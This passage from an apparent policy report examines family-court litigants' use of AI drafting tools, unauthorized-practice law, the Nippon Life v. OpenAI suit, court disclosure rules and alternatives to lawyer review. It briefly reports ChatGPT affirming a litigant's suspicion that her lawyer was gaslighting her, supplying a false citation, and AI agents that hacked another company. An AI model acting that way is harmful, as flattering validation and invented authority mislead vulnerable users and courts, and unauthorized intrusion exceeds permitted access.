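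A guided interview asks Marcus about each scheduled weekend and copies the dates into the form. The best argument that this isn't practicing law is that the lawyers who wrote the interview's rules applied the law in advance to everyone who might give those answers, not to Marcus specifically. The judge in Parsons objected to that sort of tailoring in 1999, but courts and legal aid groups now publish guided interviews themselves. A state's highest court usually has the last word on what counts as practicing law, so it is very unlikely to outlaw a tool that its own courts offer.

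An AI narrative helper is harder to classify. If it only puts Marcus's words in order and fixes the grammar, it resembles the typing that Brumbaugh was allowed to do, although she had to type what the customer wrote. If it leaves out his remark that he agreed to swap a weekend because the remark weakens his motion, it has made a lawyer's decision, and a bad one. Asking follow-up questions falls between these two cases, even when users answer in their own words, as they do with Ontario's Narrative Assistant.

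Some existing exemptions fit these tools better than others. Texas exempts software in general terms, so there is a good argument that its exemption covers a tool with a clear warning. North Carolina's statute fits badly because it requires a lawyer to review the text in advance, which isn't possible for sentences a model hasn't written yet.

With a general chatbot, Marcus can ask whether to seek contempt or make-up time. If it tells him to seek contempt, it has applied the law to his facts and recommended a course of action. Brumbaugh broke the rule by doing less. In most states, it wouldn't help that the chatbot never claimed to be a lawyer, since she didn't either. It is unsettled whether a company practices law through a program whose answers none of its employees chose. In Janson, the judge could trace each clause to a rule a person had written, which isn't possible with a language model.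 But the company trained the model, sells it and decides which requests it should refuse.

Asking Elena whether she could breathe makes her request safer and more accurate. Unfortunately, under this test it also makes the tool look more like a lawyer, because the question comes from knowing what the judge needs. A program that only polished her first paragraph and left out the choking would be on firmer legal ground.

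### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A pending lawsuit in Chicago may be the first in which a court decides whether an AI company practices law through its chatbot. The case concerns disability insurance, but the pattern will be familiar to family judges.

Graciela Dela Torre had insurance through her employer, and Nippon Life stopped her payments in 2021. She sued, settled in January 2024 and gave up all further claims about the policy. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she couldn't. According to the insurer's complaint, Nippon Life (2026), she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted.

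The judge turned her down in February 2025, writing that "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen a lawsuit. Nippon says she filed 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements in that case. In a second lawsuit, it counts another 44 motions and similar papers, plus 14 separate requests that the court accept some fact as established. One of these requests cited Carr v. Gateway, supposedly a 2013 ruling about arbitration, but the citation leads to a dispute over overtime pay. ChatGPT gave the same false citation when Nippon's side asked it about the case.

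Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 but did not name Dela Torre as a defendant. It claims that OpenAI induced her to break the settlement, aided her abuse of the court process, and practiced law without a license. It is seeking $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. Nippon relies on a 1933 Illinois decision that defines law practice to include preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" on legal matters.

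In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its argument that ChatGPT is "not a person" and doesn't use any legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also argues that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with the help of a tool, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. It says the judge in her own cases was the right person to deal with bad arguments, and that a program that predicts words can't intend to break up a settlement.

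Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the model, and Nippon alleges that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them. Nippon also pointed to OpenAI's report on AI agents that hacked into another company. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which sounds like more than word prediction.

Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in praising ChatGPT as a legal tool while denying that it can give legal advice. A law book doesn't read a letter from someone's lawyer and tell her that he is manipulating her, although it shows that the two positions are not so hard to reconcile, since it too is useful and has no intentions. OpenAI's terms are also awkward for the company. According to Nippon's complaint, they have barred people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice since October 29, 2025, and it is hard to see how anyone could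 use it to draft motions for her own lawsuit without getting such advice.

Nippon's case also has weaknesses. Illinois has a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit, but Nippon sued under an older law about unlicensed people. That law treats a violation as contempt of court. It protects the person who receives the advice, and Nippon is that person's opponent, so a judge could decide that it doesn't entitle Nippon to damages.

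The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, and no ruling on OpenAI's request appears to have been reported by early December. If Nippon wins, a mother who has to answer repeated AI-written motions from her former husband could try to recover her costs from the chatbot's maker. AI companies might then stop their chatbots from drafting court papers, and she would lose that help too.

### False advertising, and a New York bill

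Regulators can act against a legal AI tool without deciding whether it practices law. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused DoNotPay of deceiving customers by advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" and claiming that it could stand in for a human one. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its service worked as well as a lawyer and hadn't employed any lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

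The FTC's final order in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence. The order came years after many of those customers had paid, and a refund can't restore lost time with a child. It also doesn't address tools that draft badly but make only modest claims in their advertising.

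New York's legislature has considered a bill that would go further. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) notes that a person who poses as a doctor and gives harmful medical advice can face criminal charges, and argues that people should be able to sue when a chatbot does the same. The bill covers lawyers as well as doctors, veterinarians and other licensed professions.

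The first version of the New York bill made a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that would be illegal if an unlicensed person gave it, even if the chatbot never claimed to have a license. A disclaimer wouldn't remove that liability, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. A company might have been liable, for example, if its chatbot told a mother that she had grounds for a protective order. A New York State Bar Association committee backed the bill in January in a *Memorandum in Support* (2026). *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), a commentary in Bloomberg Law, objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended.

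The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), which its sponsors narrowed in May 2026, would forbid an operator to "knowingly permit" a chatbot to pose as a real or invented member of a licensed profession. A chatbot that says it isn't a lawyer could probably still write a whole custody petition under the bill. The Assembly version reached its final reading stage on June 1, and the Senate bill went to the Rules Committee on June 5, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). The Senate bill was still in committee in September, and it will lapse at the end of 2026 unless both houses pass it.

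### Is legal advice free speech?

A New York lawsuit challenges the state's ban on nonlawyers giving legal advice. Upsolve, a nonprofit that helps people with debt, wants to train nonlawyers, such as the pastor John Udo-Okon, to advise people sued by creditors. The advice would be free and would cover only the state's one-page answer form, according to the Southern District of New York's decision in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James*. Between 70% and 90% of New York's debt collection cases end in a default judgment, usually because the person sued never answered.

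Upsolve argues that advice is speech, so the First Amendment protects it. In 2022 a federal judge agreed and stopped the state from enforcing its rules on practicing law against the program. He reasoned that the rules restrict speech because of its content. Courts rarely uphold such rules because the state has to show that no narrower rule would work.

In September 2025 the federal appeals court reversed this, in an opinion by Judge Sullivan. The court accepted that the rules restrict speech, but held that they target the setting in which someone gives advice, not any particular message. The state therefore had to meet an easier standard, which required an important interest and a rule that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

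A new trial judge applied that standard in March 2026 and ruled for the state. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) prints long extracts from the ruling. The judge wrote that Upsolve may post its training guide online, including its advice on when to raise each defense, but can't use unlicensed people to advise someone on their own case, because that is where people are most likely to rely on bad advice. He noted that volunteers who have completed two semesters of law school can get an exemption by working in an approved program run by lawyers.

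The Supreme Court refused later that month to review the appeals court's 2025 decision, but Upsolve has appealed the new ruling. In June the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favors lighter regulation, filed a brief supporting Upsolve, *Brief of the Manhattan Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (Shapiro, 2026). Shapiro argues that New York won without presenting any evidence that its rules prevent harm, and that Chiles v. Salazar, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about what therapists may say to their clients, has undermined the precedent behind the ruling.

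Advocates for the poor are on both sides of the dispute. Civil legal services organizations sided with the state, while the NAACP, the National Center for Access to Justice and libertarian groups sided with Upsolve, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*.

An AI tool would be hard to place under the judge's distinction between publishing information and giving one-to-one advice. Suppose a court published a guide to protective orders and someone built a chatbot that could only quote from it. Every sentence would be public information, which anyone may publish. But the chatbot would pick out the sentences that fit Elena's case, and she would rely on that selection. The judge's worry about one-to-one advice applies to the chatbot at least as much as to a trained volunteer. Unless Upsolve wins its appeal, the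 free-speech argument gives AI companies little protection in New York.

### How states could change the rules

Reformers and their opponents mostly argue over four positions: keep the ban, exempt software that carries warnings, protect tools that their makers have tested, or license the providers. The National Center for State Courts adds a fifth option, following Alaska in punishing only people who claim to be lawyers. The choice greatly affects which tools parents end up using.

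| Position | Tool built for family court forms | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban | At risk if it asks legally informed questions | At risk on paper, but nobody has enforced the rule successfully |
| Exempt software with warnings | Lawful with a clear warning | Probably lawful with a clear warning |
| Safe harbor for tested tools | Lawful if it registers and meets the conditions | Left out of the Center's model rule |
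| License providers | Lawful once a regulator approves it | Would need approval in every state that requires it |
| Punish only false lawyers | Lawful if it doesn't claim to be a lawyer | The same |

The case for keeping the ban is that people who can't afford a lawyer are also the least able to spot bad advice, and a license at least guarantees that the adviser has some training and can be disciplined. That would be more persuasive if parents didn't go on using ChatGPT despite the ban, while the developers of specialized tools worry about lawsuits. Bednarz and Byram (2025), in *Regulating AI in the Delivery of Consumer-Facing Legal Services*, describe existing rules as casting "a chill" over new tools. OpenAI can afford to fight Nippon for years, but a legal aid group with a custody form couldn't afford one such lawsuit.

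An exemption like the Texas one is a simple way to remove that fear. But it sets no standard for quality, so a tool that leaves the strongest fact out of every third request is as lawful as a good one if both carry the warning. Markovich (2025) argues in *Scaling Justice* that consumer protection and product liability laws already guard against such harm. Those laws do let people sue, but a woman whose petition failed because of an omission would have to discover that the software caused it, and would then probably need a lawyer to prove it.

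The Center's model safe harbor would require more of a company that markets an AI tool for legal help. The company would have to register every year, state prominently that no lawyer provides the service, test the tool's accuracy regularly, secure users' data and give people a way to report errors. A regulator could audit the company, investigate complaints and suspend it. The company couldn't disclaim liability to its users, which would give them more protection than a chatbot's usual terms.

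The model rule requires "reasonable measures" to test a tool but sets no minimum score, so a tool could qualify with a high error rate as long as someone measured it. The rule also leaves out general-purpose AI that isn't marketed for legal help. That is understandable, since nobody can test ChatGPT on every court's forms, but the tool most parents use would face none of these conditions.

Licensing requires a regulator to approve a tool before the public can use it. Utah has tried this since 2020 through a regulatory sandbox, in which approved companies may provide otherwise forbidden legal services and report data on harm. No company in the program had used advanced generative AI as of August 2025, when the Center wrote that Washington and Minnesota were working on similar programs. The Center warns that such programs need money and expert staff, and that companies hesitate to invest in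 a tool that may have to shut down when a pilot ends.

States have moved slowly on this. Colorado's supreme court set up a group to consider changing its rules to address AI after a state commission asked for a review in January 2024, but it had published no proposal by the time of the Center's paper. None of the state rules that the Center described was adopted specifically for generative AI.

The safe harbor seems the best of these positions for family court, if it includes a pass mark for omissions and invented facts. A tool that covers one state's protective order form is narrow enough for its makers to test thoroughly. The safe harbor would also stop penalizing tools for asking the questions that make a sworn statement accurate.

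### England and Wales

England and Wales reserve much less work to lawyers. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities, including speaking for someone in court and conducting a case on their behalf. Ordinary legal advice is not on the list, so anyone may charge a father for advice on where his son should live. They may generally also help him word his statement. An AI tool can do the same as long as the father runs his own case. The question in the Nippon case would be unlikely to arise there in the same form.

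The drawback is that users have less protection when the advice is bad. A client of a regulated law firm can complain to the Legal Ombudsman and can usually rely on the firm's compulsory insurance if they make a claim, but the user of an unregulated chatbot can do neither. In discussions held for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, members of the public expected free AI legal services to offer less protection than paid ones, but they were uncomfortable where this exposed people to harm (LSB, 2026). They wanted minimum standards on privacy, accuracy and AI that acts without the user's consent.

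A company can also choose to be regulated. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield AI, a law firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The client has to approve each step, and the regulator said the system would not propose case law, because of the risk of fabricated citations. Named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces. The firm handles debt claims, so a parent who wants a child arrangements order can't use it.

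## Do warnings, disclosure rules and sanctions make up for the missing lawyer?

At a law firm like Garfield AI, named solicitors are responsible for what the software writes. When a parent files a chatbot's draft, courts hold the parent responsible. They warn people about AI, require some to declare or certify its use, and penalize some who file false material. These measures can stop some fabricated citations, but they replace little else in a lawyer's review and don't identify facts missing from the draft.

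### Warnings

In September 2025, California's courts published *Using AI?*, a one-page public notice that lists drafting court papers among the things AI may help with and gives instructions for doing so safely. A parent without legal training can follow only some of those instructions.

| Instruction | Can she follow it? |
|---|---|
| Make sure the court allows AI | Usually, by asking the clerk, though a single judge may have a separate rule |
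| Double-check anything AI gives you | Yes for her own facts, mostly no for the law |
| Ask the AI for sources and check them | She can find out whether a case exists, but perhaps not whether it supports the point |
| Check that forms and websites are from California and a trusted source | Yes |
| Make sure all court papers are correct | Only if she already knows what correct papers contain |
| Talk to a lawyer | Rarely, since the cost of a lawyer is usually why she is using AI |
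| Don't share personal or private information | Not if she wants a statement about her own family |

Checking a form's source is the easiest of these. It would stop a mother from filing another state's petition, but not from filing CH-100 when she needs DV-100, because both are genuine California forms.

The privacy instruction is the hardest to obey. Elena could leave out her name and address, but she couldn't get help describing the choking without telling the AI about it. The instruction would be easier to follow if the courts listed what to leave out. The notice also warns that AI translations can contain mistakes, especially in legal terms, but a Spanish speaker who needs the translation can't check the English herself.

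Canadian courts can adapt *Artificial Intelligence*, a model text from the Action Committee on Modernizing Court Operations. It gives better advice on choosing a tool, explaining that one built with legal experts for court users is more reliable than a general one and that a free tool may carry a bigger privacy risk. But it also suggests using AI to find court decisions that apply to one's case, a task in which chatbots are known to make things up, though it does warn about that risk.

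Neither text tells people to compare the finished draft with what they told the chatbot. A parent can make this check better than any other, because she knows what happened and the judge doesn't. Even a good instruction may not be enough, since the volunteers in Stanford's tests readily accepted polished text.

### Alaska's traffic lights

Alaska's court system tried to give more specific advice. Butler (2026), in *When courts meet GenAI*, reports that a team led by Stacey Marz, the administrative director behind the AVA chatbot, wanted to sort uses of AI into traffic-light categories, from safer to riskier, and give examples of good prompts. The team gave up after several drafts.

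One problem was that the same use can be low-risk or high-risk depending on the context. A father who asks a chatbot what "service" means is safe if he is only curious, but if he relies on the answer to conclude that emailing the mother is enough, his hearing may not go ahead. The other problem was that any example made the court sound as if it endorsed a tool, or was directing people to an approach whose results it couldn't guarantee.

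The team decided to train the people who already help litigants, such as clerks, librarians and self-help center staff. When someone brings an AI draft to the counter, staff might begin with "Many people are exploring AI tools right now," then explain why court filings need extra care and point the person to the court's material. Staff should assume that a flawed filing is an honest attempt.

This is probably more useful than a notice, because a clerk who has the draft can see that the form comes from another state or lacks a signature. But the rule against advice still applies. A clerk who reads Marcus's request for contempt can't tell him that asking for make-up weekends would be better, and wouldn't know that he had agreed to miss one of his weekends. Butler also notes that many courts have no contact with litigants before they file.

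New York's courts are considering something similar to California's notice. In the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), their advisory committee on AI describes a plan to add guidance on AI to the written information that people without lawyers receive at the start of a case, and perhaps to post videos. That timing suits the parent who has to respond, but the parent who opened the case has already filed her most important document by then.

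### Courts that require a declaration

Some courts and tribunals require people to disclose when AI helped write a document. Canada's Federal Court requires anyone who files a document with AI-generated content to declare it in the first paragraph, and lets them limit the declaration to particular paragraphs (*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings*, 2024). That court hears immigration and other federal cases, not custody disputes. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Practice notice* (2026) sets a declaration rule that expressly covers self-represented parties and took effect on September 7, 2026. It exempts spelling and grammar checks that don't materially change the wording. Nova Scotia's provincial court also requires litigants to identify their use of AI.

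Some American federal courts have similar rules. The Northern District of Texas requires litigants to disclose on the first page of a filing that AI helped write it, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation. Judge Broderick, a federal judge in New York, requires a certification about AI. He may sanction a party who leaves it out and strike the document, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. A litigant could therefore have a truthful document struck because she didn't know about one judge's rule.

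Few people obey the Canadian rule on declaring AI use. Chief Justice Paul Crampton said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 declared AI, according to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. The court had by then posted videos in which judges explain how to comply, Schmitz (2024) reported in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*. Crampton doesn't believe that so few people use AI. When speakers at legal conferences ask who uses it, more than half the room raise their hands, he said in Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*. If lawyers, who have to know the court's rules, ignore this one, parents without lawyers are unlikely to comply more often.

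A judge also learns very little from a declaration of AI use. It doesn't identify which sentence is wrong, and as AI drafting becomes normal, whether people declare it will depend more on their honesty than on how risky their drafts are.

### New York's opposite choice

Since June 1, 2026, the policy of New York's state courts, including family courts, has been that courts should not forbid lawyers or parties to prepare papers with AI or require them to disclose its use, under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026). Individual judges can still set their own AI rules, according to NYSBA's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System Has* (2026), so some may still require disclosure.

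The order includes a model rule that judges can choose to adopt. Under it, a lawyer or party who signs a paper certifies that they have carefully reviewed it and that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material." The definition of a paper includes affidavits, so the rule covers invented facts as well as cases. Elena could break it by signing the chatbot's claim that Daniel had "a long history of violence" if she couldn't back it up. The draft that left out Leo's inhaler would comply, because an omission isn't a fabrication.

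The advisory committee rejected a disclosure rule for several reasons. New York already penalized false statements of fact and frivolous arguments, whether or not AI was involved. Federal judges' separate rules had become hard to track, and many were vague enough to discourage people from using helpful tools. AI is also so common in ordinary software that people may use it without knowing. Finally, the committee saw no reason to ask how someone wrote a paper if the signer had checked it.

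That last reason holds for lawyers but is weaker for parents. The committee didn't expect people without lawyers to have trouble understanding their duty to review what they file, but they may well understand it and still be unable to carry it out. The committee's own subcommittee on access to the courts noted that they lack lawyers' training and may not know the rules. The R Street Institute goes further and calls certification rules redundant, because professional conduct rules already require lawyers to check their citations. Those rules don't bind a mother filing for custody without a lawyer, so a reminder on the court's form would not be redundant for her.

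### Does honesty cost people their hearing?

Canada's National Self-Represented Litigants Project, a charity, objects to judges refusing to read self-represented litigants' submissions because AI generated them. Its executive director, Leitch (2025), wrote in *The Inevitability of AI in Court* that some judges have done this. Where disclosure is optional, a party with a lawyer can use an expensive legal AI tool and say nothing, while a person who admits using ChatGPT may have their written argument go unread. Leitch thinks requiring everyone to disclose would be fairer, but asks what judges would then do with the information.

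The Federal Court had explained in a notice the year before that the declaration is only meant to inform the court and the other parties so that they can "govern themselves accordingly". That leaves open what a judge should do with a declared draft, and a litigant cannot know whether her declaration affected how the judge read her papers.

Leitch's objection is stronger in family court than in most other courts. A judge who refuses to read a legal argument can still look up the law, but one who refuses to read a mother's account of an assault may have no other evidence of it. If he distrusts an account written with AI help, he can ask her about it at the hearing, which also tests whether the facts came from her.

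### The rules family courts have made for themselves

Australia has a rule written partly for family cases, the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *FCFCOA Practice Direction*, issued on May 29, 2026. It applies to both lawyers and self-represented litigants. Only expert witnesses must routinely disclose AI use. Everyone else must be able to explain, if asked, which tool they used and how they checked the result. The Federal Court of Australia, the country's general federal court, instead requires disclosure in stated circumstances under its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)*.

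The family court's rule covers more of a lawyer's review than any other rule here. Users must check that each case they cite exists and supports their point, and they can't rely on AI alone to do so. An affidavit must be based on what the witness knows and written in the witness's own words, which directly guards against embellishment. Signing a document indicates that the signer considers it accurate, appropriate and "complete", so the rule also covers omissions, at least formally.

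Several of the court's requirements would be hard for a parent to meet together. Users must turn off a chatbot's web search where they can, for privacy, but chatbots that search the web are less likely to invent cases. Users must also turn off the chat history, which is the easiest record of how they used the tool. They must not put confidential or sensitive information into a public AI tool, as opposed to a "closed" one, which the court defines as not generally accessible to the public. Read strictly, this rule leaves a woman without a lawyer almost no tool for drafting an account of violence, while her husband's law firm can use a closed one.

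The court has noticed the imbalance. Lawyers should reduce it where possible, for example by offering to use their own tool to write the first draft of a joint chronology when the other party would have to do it by hand. That could save a parent many hours, though she would need to check the list of events prepared by the other side's lawyer.

England and Wales have no comparable family rule yet. In May 2026, the Family Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the family courts' rules, was still considering whether it needed any (*May 2026 Meeting Minutes*, 2026). A separate group under a High Court judge, Mr Justice McKendrick, had commissioned reports on AI. Members worried about people without lawyers who use AI without realizing that it may be inaccurate or expose confidential facts, and one participant raised the idea of printing warnings on court orders. AI was on the committee's agenda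 again in July.

Work on the civil courts is further along, but it won't directly help these parents. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) proposes declarations in particular circumstances and exempts tasks such as transcription and spell-checking. The Law Gazette reports that the paper doesn't cover litigants in person. Yet all three reported family cases about AI by early 2026 involved litigants in person, according to Family Law's *Artificial Intelligence & the Family Courts*.

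In November, Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service, called the existing protections a "patchwork" that was wholly inadequate. She warned that people who rely on tools such as ChatGPT before going to court have no redress when the tools get it wrong (Hilborne, 2026, *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”*).

### Penalties for people without lawyers

Most people without lawyers who file AI-invented citations seem to get a warning, according to New York's committee. Its main example is Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, a 2024 Colorado appeal in which the judges also listed similar cases. The harshest outcome it describes came in Kruse v. Karlen, also in 2024, when a Missouri appeals court dismissed a self-represented man's appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000. Only two of the 24 cases in his brief were real, and he said he had paid an online consultant he thought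 was a lawyer.

That impression dates from the end of 2025 and isn't based on a count, and judges may have become less patient since. Still, $10,000 is far below the $109,700 that a court ordered the Oregon lawyer to pay, though it could be a much heavier burden for someone who can't afford a lawyer.

Judges have to weigh the litigant's lack of training against the harm that false authorities do to everyone else. In an English family case, Lord Justice Baker expressed sympathy for litigants in person but held that they are no less responsible for the accuracy of their material, according to Local Government Lawyer. False authorities can mislead the court, and they cause the other family members expense and distress while a judge checks them. In the Australian appeal Helmold & Mariya, the judges reminded all litigants of their duty not to mislead the court, according to Solicitors Journal's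 *Does AI Help Or Hinder Litigants-in-Person in the Family Court?*.

Australia's family court has since gone further by refusing to accept a lack of understanding as an excuse for careless use of AI. It can disregard the material, order the person to pay costs or impose another penalty. Marz takes the gentler view that courts should educate and correct people who are doing their best.

Marz is right that a penalty can't deter a first mistake by someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases. A penalty makes more sense after a warning, or when someone denies using AI and the judge finds that they did. Judges also need to consider who a penalty would harm. If a judge disregards a mother's affidavit because it cites a fake case, the child may lose the protection that the true facts in it would have supported. The judge can strike the citation and keep the facts, which rarely depend on it.

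### What the measures leave undone

The table shows how far each measure covers the seven tasks that make up a lawyer's review. "Staff" means court staff trained to talk about AI, as in Alaska.

| Task | Warning | Staff | Disclosure | Certification | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the remedy and form | Slightly | Explain forms, not which remedy to seek | No | No | No |
| Draw out missing facts | No | No | No | No | No |
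| Check facts against evidence | Leaves it to the litigant | No | No | Leaves it to the litigant | Only after someone exposes a false fact |
| Check the law | Helps find fake cases | Point to official sources | May prompt the judge to check | Leaves it to the litigant | Only after someone finds the error |
| Check court, deadlines and service | Slightly | Often | No | No | No |
| Look for harm in other cases | Only through privacy advice | No | No | No | No |
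| Take responsibility | Reminds the litigant | No | No | Restates her duty | Enforce it |

These measures cover the last row best, but they add least there, because a self-represented litigant was already responsible for what she signed, and a reminder doesn't give her a lawyer's skill at finding errors.

The second row is empty because every measure deals only with what is already written. Only a question, not a warning, declaration or penalty, can prompt Elena to say that she couldn't breathe.

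Courts have given reasons for warnings, disclosure rules and sanctions, but hardly any data on their effects. New York's committee based its argument on existing duties and the confusion that federal rules had caused, not on error rates. Canada's figure of three or four declarations shows that people ignored the rule, but not whether following it would reduce errors. In spring 2026, when many courts already had AI rules, courts were reporting new fabricated citations at a rising rate. The rules may still have helped, since AI use was also growing and there could have been even more errors without them.

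A court could test whether its own warning works by showing it to a randomly chosen half of the people who start an online form, then having lawyers count the errors in both groups' papers. CLEO's trial of guided interviews already compares the quality of forms in this way. The lawyers would also have to interview the people who filed, because a finished form doesn't show what its author forgot to mention.

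## What could do the work of a lawyer's review?

Courts can warn people about AI and punish careless use, but someone still has to check the draft. Software can do part of the checking. Advocates who aren't lawyers, court staff and judges can do more, and a supplier can test its tool before anyone relies on it. No single safeguard covers all seven tasks in a lawyer's review. The table lists the best available substitute for each task and the main gap that substitute leaves.

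| Task | Best available substitute | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the remedy and form | A guided interview that starts with danger and existing orders | Choices of strategy, such as make-up time or contempt |
| Draw out missing facts | A fixed list of neutral questions, then a trained advocate | Facts nobody thinks to ask about |
| Check facts against evidence | An advocate who goes through the messages and records | Evidence that the other side holds |
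| Check the law | Wording and citations that a lawyer approved in advance | Unusual facts, and appeals |
| Check court, deadlines and service | Fixed-rule calculators, then the clerk | Disputed points, such as whether an absence was temporary |
| Look for harm in other cases | Questions that stop the draft and direct the person to a lawyer | People who can't reach a lawyer |
| Take responsibility | A licensed or supervised advocate, or a supplier that can't disclaim liability | Losses that money can't repair |

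### Checks that software can make

Software is most reliable on questions with one right answer. Locking a form's printed wording is the simplest protection, and it would have prevented the changes to fixed terms in the employment contracts that Lauritsen and Westermann tested.

Users also shouldn't be able to make some choices themselves. Hagan and Al Haider report that a Stanford team let tenants decide how long a landlord would have to answer their letter, and distressed users demanded changes within 24 hours. The legal aid partner pointed out that the deadline was a legal matter, not a preference, and the team set a standard one. A family court tool should also set standard notice periods, because an angry parent may choose one that weakens the request.

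A checklist of required facts addresses a weakness that people have with or without AI. In an experiment that Lou and Shin describe, Toy-Cronin and colleagues (2022) had lay people and trained lawyers write claims from the same facts in a mock online court. The lay writers were worse at reporting legally relevant details, and sometimes mentioned them without a clear purpose. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, rated the lay claims lower overall, though there were exceptions in both groups. Since both groups had the same facts, the lay writers probably had trouble recognizing which ones mattered, and a good list of questions gives people that knowledge.

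The program should accept "I don't know" and "that didn't happen" as complete answers. Otherwise a petitioner who can't get past a question about a date may guess and then swear to the guess.

The safest way to handle citations is to have the program copy them from a library of cases that a lawyer has read and summarized, because models have often invented cases. Lou and Shin cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of questions about federal cases and Llama 2 on 88%. Current chatbots are much better, but Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) reported more than 1,700 court cases involving invented facts, cases or laws by July 2026. A library prevents invented cases, but the program could still cite a real case that doesn't fit, and someone has to remove cases that a higher court overturns. Most family filings need no citations, so few tools need a library.

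Calculators can handle dates and sums, such as Ava's six months in Texas or the interest on unpaid support. Software could also compare a sworn account with documents. If Leo's mother photographed the hospital's discharge paper, a program could flag that the date on it differs from the one she typed. No published test seems to show how well such comparisons work in family cases, and they can't help with a document the parent doesn't have.

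### Answers that should stop the draft

Some answers mean that a person needs human help before writing any more. Ordinary yes-or-no questions can get these answers, so the decision to stop doesn't have to depend on a language model.

| What the person reports | Why the draft should stop | Whom to contact |
|---|---|---|
| The other person can get into her phone or accounts | He may read the draft | An advocate, from a safe device |
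| Police have charged her, or she says she hit back | A prosecutor can use her sworn words | A criminal defense lawyer |
| Another state's court has already made an order | This court may have no power to change it | A lawyer, or self-help staff for the procedure |
| He faces jail over unpaid support | He may be entitled to a free lawyer | The court, before he swears to his finances |

Instead of asking about immigration status, a tool can tell every user that anyone who isn't a citizen should talk to an immigration lawyer before signing, and store nothing. Asking for a petitioner's status would create a record of it, which the other side might later obtain.

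It is harder to settle how firmly a program should stop. The Stanford team that screened criminal records for lawyers found that gentle disclaimers weren't enough, and added "hard stops" that the user must read and acknowledge. But a stop can also turn away an eligible person before anyone has looked at the case. An early version of another team's telephone hotline told some callers at the end of the call that they didn't qualify for help. Because of this risk, the team replaced that message with a provisional flag for a staff member to review.

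A protective order tool should follow the hotline's example. It can pause, explain the danger and offer a number to call, but it should let the petitioner file if nobody answers. A guest speaker in the Stanford course warned against tools that help with one task and then leave the user at a "cliff". A tool that recommends a nine-to-five office at 11 p.m. leaves the petitioner without help in the same way, so whoever runs it has to arrange for someone to answer.

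### A short review by a lawyer

A lawyer can improve a draft without taking over the case. Attorneys at one of Stanford's legal aid partners spend 30 to 60 minutes writing a letter asking a landlord to accommodate a tenant's disability. Checking a draft should take less time, particularly if the tool shows its sources. The team working on eviction notices put the statute, the reason and the exact words of the notice beside each finding, so that a supervising attorney could review a case in a few minutes.

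That team argued that a tool with 70% accuracy and mandatory attorney sign-off is safer than one with 95% accuracy and no sign-off. The figures are illustrations, not measurements. Out of 100 answers, the first tool gets 30 wrong and the second gets 5 wrong, so the first is safer only if the attorney catches more than 25 of its 30 errors, or over five in six. An attorney who has just approved forty sound drafts in a row may not catch that many.

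Omissions are the hardest errors for a reviewer to catch. A lawyer who reads only the bad version of Elena's request learns about an argument and a grab, as the judge would, but not about the lost breath. To find that out, the lawyer needs to see what Elena typed or, better, talk to her.

LawHelp Interactive, the free platform for legal forms, already has a feature called Connect that lets a legal aid lawyer or other advocate review and edit the user's answers as well as the finished form. Lauritsen and Westermann's proposed automatic assessment would fit here, though they haven't tested whether it helps reviewers find more omissions. The petitioner should approve any edits, because she is the one who swears to them.

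Sometimes the reviewer should read the chat as well. The Stanford team with the letter-writing chatbot realized that a conversation can mislead someone and leave no trace in the final letter. For example, a chatbot might tell a father that he doesn't need to attend the hearing, and then write him a faultless response.

### Advocates who are not lawyers

Several states let trained people without a law license give limited legal help, which could make review available to many more litigants. Alaska, Arizona and Utah have the most relevant programs.

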